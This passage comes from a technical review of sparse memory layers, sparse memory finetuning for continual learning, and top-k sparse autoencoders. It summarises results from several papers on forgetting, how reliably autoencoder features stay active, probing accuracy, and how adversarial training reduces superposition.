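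Comparing a query with a million keys for every token would be slow. Lample, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2019), in *Large Memory Layers with Product Keys*, therefore built each key from two halves. Two lists of 1,024 half-keys give 1,048,576 full keys, and the drive to a full key is the sum of the drives to its halves. The layer makes only 2,048 comparisons, takes the k best halves from each list and searches their combinations, which always include the k best full keys. Sharing halves makes the keys less flexible, because changing one half-key alters 1,024 full keys.

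Berges and colleagues scaled this design to 64 million keys. In a model with 373 million parameters, they replaced three feed-forward layers with lookups into a shared memory of about a million slots. The score on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, rose from 17.7 to 28.1. A mixture-of-experts model with more total parameters scored 19.9. This is good evidence that a sparse lookup can store many facts, although the memory model had almost four times as many parameters as the dense one.

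### Updating only selected slots

A learning step that changes only the values of the winning slots should leave most of the memory unchanged. *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a model with 1.3 billion parameters. The researchers replaced its middle feed-forward layer with a memory of a million slots, from which each token read 32 slots in each of four parallel lookups.

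Training every slot that the new text used still caused catastrophic forgetting, because some slots serve general purposes, such as predicting grammar, and many inputs use them. If tokens used slots at random, two tokens with 128 winners each would share only 0.016 slots on average, and forgetting would hardly be a problem. In the fly, real odours likewise share more Kenyon cells than chance predicts. Training on batches of text makes the overlap worse. A batch of 64 sequences with 64 tokens each makes about 524,000 lookups, so the code is sparse for each token but not for the batch.

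Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues therefore scored each slot by how specific it was to the new text. They recorded which slots 1,000 batches of ordinary training text used. The score of slot i is

(share of the batch's lookups that hit slot i) × log[1,001 / (b_i + 1)],

where b_i is the number of those 1,000 batches that used the slot. A slot that all of them used scores zero, however often the new text uses it. If only nine used it, the logarithm is 4.6. Training then changes only the values of the highest-scoring slots and freezes everything else, including the keys. Old inputs therefore keep exactly the same winners, which avoids the drifting features that could damage a random sparse code.

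In the main test, the model learned 1,000 facts one at a time, each from a batch of paraphrases, and updated 500 slots per step. The researchers compared this with full fine-tuning, which trains every weight, and with LoRA, which trains small added matrices. They measured forgetting as the relative drop in the model's score on NaturalQuestions, a different set of factual questions.

| Method | Drop on NaturalQuestions |
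|---|---|
| Selected memory slots | 11% |
| LoRA | 71% |
| Full fine-tuning | 89% |

The selected updates learned the new facts at least as well as the other two methods. In one control, full fine-tuning of the same memory model caused much more forgetting, so the memory layer alone does not protect old knowledge. In another, choosing slots only by how often the batch used them gave similar learning but more forgetting, so it matters which slots change as well as how many.

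The comparison is somewhat uneven because the memory model started with better scores and used a different training algorithm from the other two methods. It still forgot less when all three used the same algorithm. In a second test, the models learned from 1,824 Wikipedia passages, and the memory model again reached the same performance with much less forgetting. Both tests involve facts, which suit a lookup table, and Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues have not yet tested skills such as coding.

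In a smaller follow-up with similar results, *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026), Goyal, Kanchi and colleagues replaced three layers of an existing half-billion-parameter model with memory layers, which they retrained to restore the model's general ability. Full fine-tuning on new questions then made the model worse at school mathematics problems, while sparse updates caused little forgetting. Choosing slots by a different score helped on one dataset but caused slightly more forgetting on another, so the best selection rule probably depends on the task.

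### Top-k sparse autoencoders

A top-k sparse autoencoder expands a vector of activations x into a wide code z and then tries to rebuild x from it:

z = TopK(W_enc (x − b_dec) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

The matrix W_enc has m rows and d columns, W_dec has d rows and m columns, and the two b terms are learned constants. Training minimises the average squared reconstruction error, ‖x − x̂‖². Earlier versions used ReLU instead of the top-k rule and added a penalty proportional to the sum of the activities to keep the code sparse. Two newer variants fix the number of active units only on average. BatchTopK keeps the largest activities across a batch of inputs, and JumpReLU learns a threshold for each unit.

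Each column of W_dec is a direction in activation space, and researchers hope that each one corresponds to a feature, a concept the model uses. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used typical sizes in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, expanding the 2,304 activations of Gemma-2-2B to 73,728 units and the 4,096 of Llama-3-8B to 131,072, both an expansion ratio of 32. On average, 80 to 320 units were active, a coding level of about 0.06% to 0.4%. The expansion ratio is close to the fly's, but the code is more than ten times as sparse.

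#### How much the learned weights matter

A random expansion can preserve distances without any training, while an autoencoder must learn directions that reconstruct its particular input from a few active units. Korznikov and colleagues measured what this learning adds by fixing parts of the autoencoder at random values. In one version, they fixed only the encoder, which made the model a random sparse expansion with learned thresholds and a learned readout. In another, they fixed only the decoder.

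They measured how much of the variance in the activations the reconstruction explained. They also tested how accurately the single most informative unit could identify a concept, such as the topic of a news story. Guessing gives an accuracy of 0.50. The reconstruction figures are for JumpReLU with about 160 active units, and the accuracies are for BatchTopK with about 225.

| Version | Variance explained | Accuracy with one unit |
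|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| Random decoder | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| Random encoder | 0.60 | 0.65 |

Learning both parts greatly improved the reconstruction but did little to help find a useful unit. Among tens of thousands of units, some will match a concept by chance. Asghari and colleagues found something similar in classification, where training the input weights barely helped once the layer was wide enough.

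Another version let the decoder's directions move but kept each one within a cosine similarity of 0.8 of its random starting point. It explained 0.79 of the variance, close to the fully trained autoencoder. This is weaker evidence that learning is unimportant, because each direction can still turn by up to 37°, enough to reach a similarity of about 0.6 with a direction it was unrelated to at the start.

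Good reconstruction does not guarantee that the autoencoder has found the right features either. Korznikov and colleagues tested four types of autoencoder on artificial activations generated from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When all features were equally common, the top-k autoencoder recovered 99.9% of them, while the other three types recovered almost none. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real models, all four types explained 71% of the variance, but the top-k autoencoder recovered 43% of the features and the others 7–9%.

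### Classifying with the expanded code

If the expansion makes concepts easier to separate, a linear classifier should do better on the autoencoder's units than on the raw activations. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, 2025) tested this on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page. They used activations from Gemma-2-9B and autoencoders with about 16,000, 131,000 and one million units. For each task, they selected the 16 or 128 units whose average activity differed most between the two classes and trained a logistic regression on them. They compared this with five methods trained on the raw activations, including logistic regression and a small neural network.

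For each task, they chose the method that did best on validation data, once with the autoencoder classifiers among the candidates and once without. With up to 1,024 training examples, an autoencoder classifier won the selection on 14 of the 113 tasks, but including them slightly lowered the average score on new data. They also tried harder conditions:

- training sets as small as two examples
- classes making up as little as 5% of the data
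- wrong labels on up to half of the training examples
- test data that differed from the training data, for example in language

The autoencoder classifiers gave no consistent gain in any of these conditions, and they often did worse than logistic regression on the raw activations when the test data differed from the training data.

Cover's count suggests why. Gemma-2-9B has 3,584 activations per token, so a linear readout has more weights than there are examples in the largest training set and can fit any labelling of those examples. Adding dimensions cannot improve this ability, and the classifier on the expanded code used at most 128 units. The fly's 50 channels leave much more room for improvement. The result for wrong labels is also consistent with Steinberg and colleagues' work, in which extra sparse units helped maximum-margin training but not logistic regression.

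The top-k step can also discard useful information. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) used an autoencoder with 512,000 units and k = 64. Because the top-k rule sets almost all of the code to zero, the study also trained classifiers on the drives before that step. Kantamneni and colleagues found that autoencoders with more active units gave better classifiers, while the width made little difference, which is consistent with a loss of information.

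An earlier result on images suggests that the gain depends on the input. Luther and Seung (2022), in *Sensitivity of sparse codes to image distortions*, found that a linear classifier with enough labelled examples was more accurate on sparse codes of handwritten digits than on their pixels, but the sparse codes did no better than a random network. Pixels are a poor starting point for a linear classifier, whereas a language model's activations already come from extensive training.

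### Do the same units stay active?

If a sparse autoencoder reliably describes what a model represents, small changes in wording should leave most of its active units unchanged. In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) had another language model rewrite each input 50 times, replacing one word with a synonym each time. The table shows the average share of active units that the original and rewritten inputs had in common.

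| Model | Expanded units | Shared active units |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | 16,000 | 73.4% |
| Gemma2-2B | 65,000 | 70.9% |
| Gemma2-9B | 16,000 | 71.5% |
| Gemma2-9B | 131,000 | 68.7% |
| Llama3-8B | 131,000 | 66.2% |

About 30% of the active units changed, and slightly more did in the wider autoencoders. But the units with the largest activities never switched off in this test. The threshold calculation for random expansions predicts this, since units just above the threshold switch off first. When Li, Srinivas and colleagues chose the replacement word to disrupt the code, the code lost far more of its active units.

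A random expansion with 0.1% of its units active would lose 30% of those active units if the similarity between two inputs fell to about 0.97. The synonym test did not measure how much the autoencoders' input activations changed, so it cannot show whether the autoencoders amplified the change more or less than random weights would.

Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, instead added adjectives to a noun. They compared the units active at the noun in 200 sets of sentences with up to five adjectives. Typically 20–60% of the original units switched off, and the losses grew as they added adjectives. The pattern was similar in models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. If units represent separate properties, "yellow shovel" should keep the units for "shovel" and add some for "yellow".

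Many of the lost units had been active at the same noun in earlier layers. About 80% of these had a drive close to zero when they switched off, and few had a strongly negative one, so they seem to have fallen below the threshold without being actively suppressed. Some of the loss may be appropriate, because an adjective changes the meaning of a phrase in a way that random noise does not. A strict top-k rule would make losses unavoidable, since a new unit can become active only if another switches off.

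The overlap of active units was also no better than the raw activations at grouping words into the categories people use, such as birds. Within a category, it was almost unrelated to how typical people judged each example to be. It followed the similarities in the model's own activations more closely.

### Superposition and adversarial training

Sparse autoencoders are based on the idea that a network stores more features than it has units, which is called superposition. It is the reverse of expansion, because it packs many sparse features into a small number of units. A standard toy model compresses 100 features x into 20 units and then tries to recover them:

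h = Wx, x̂ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of W gives one feature's direction in the space of the 20 units. The 100 directions cannot all be at right angles in 20 dimensions, so reading one feature also picks up a little of the others, which is called interference. If few features are active at once, the interference is small, and a negative constant b can then remove most of it.

An attacker can make the interference add up. Suppose the 100 directions are random, with a typical inner product of about 0.22 between any two, and 99 features each change by 0.05. If the signs of the changes are random, the reading of the remaining feature typically moves by 0.11. If the attacker chooses the signs so that every change pushes the reading in the same direction, it moves by about 0.88.

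*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) found that vulnerability to adversarial attacks closely followed the number of features stored per unit. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) confirmed this with stronger attacks, apart from a dip where features settled into pairs of opposite directions. It also found that adversarial training reduced the number of features per unit.

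The evidence from a real image network is less direct because nobody can count its true features. Gorton and Lewis found that sparse autoencoders with the same number of active units reconstructed the activations of adversarially trained networks more accurately, which they take as a sign of less superposition. In the last stage of an ordinary network, a strong attack raised the number of active autoencoder units from 126 to 351.

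In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) proposed that adversarial training reduces superposition by making a network stop representing the features that an attack can easily corrupt. Elimadi trained the same toy model with and without attacked inputs, at four levels of feature sparsity. The adversarially trained model represented fewer features at every level.

A second experiment fixed in advance which features were vulnerable by making 30 features strong (values multiplied by 6) and 70 weak (values multiplied by 0.2). The adversarially trained model dropped exactly the 70 weak features at all four sparsity levels, while ordinary training dropped none at the two highest levels. The 30 features left in the adversarially trained model still shared 20 units, so superposition fell but did not disappear.

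The experimental design makes this outcome likely, because the attack could change the input by a tenth of its average length, roughly five to eight times the value of an active weak feature. No network of this kind could protect such a feature. Elimadi also limited the main experiments to the range of sparsity in which adversarial training consistently dropped more features, and notes that the results can depend on the ratio between strong and weak values.

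Elimadi also reports that the dropped features interfered more with the others. This result is hard to interpret because the printed formula for interference compares the 20 units with one another instead of the 100 features. The toy model also reconstructs its input instead of classifying it, so the explanation remains untested for real networks.
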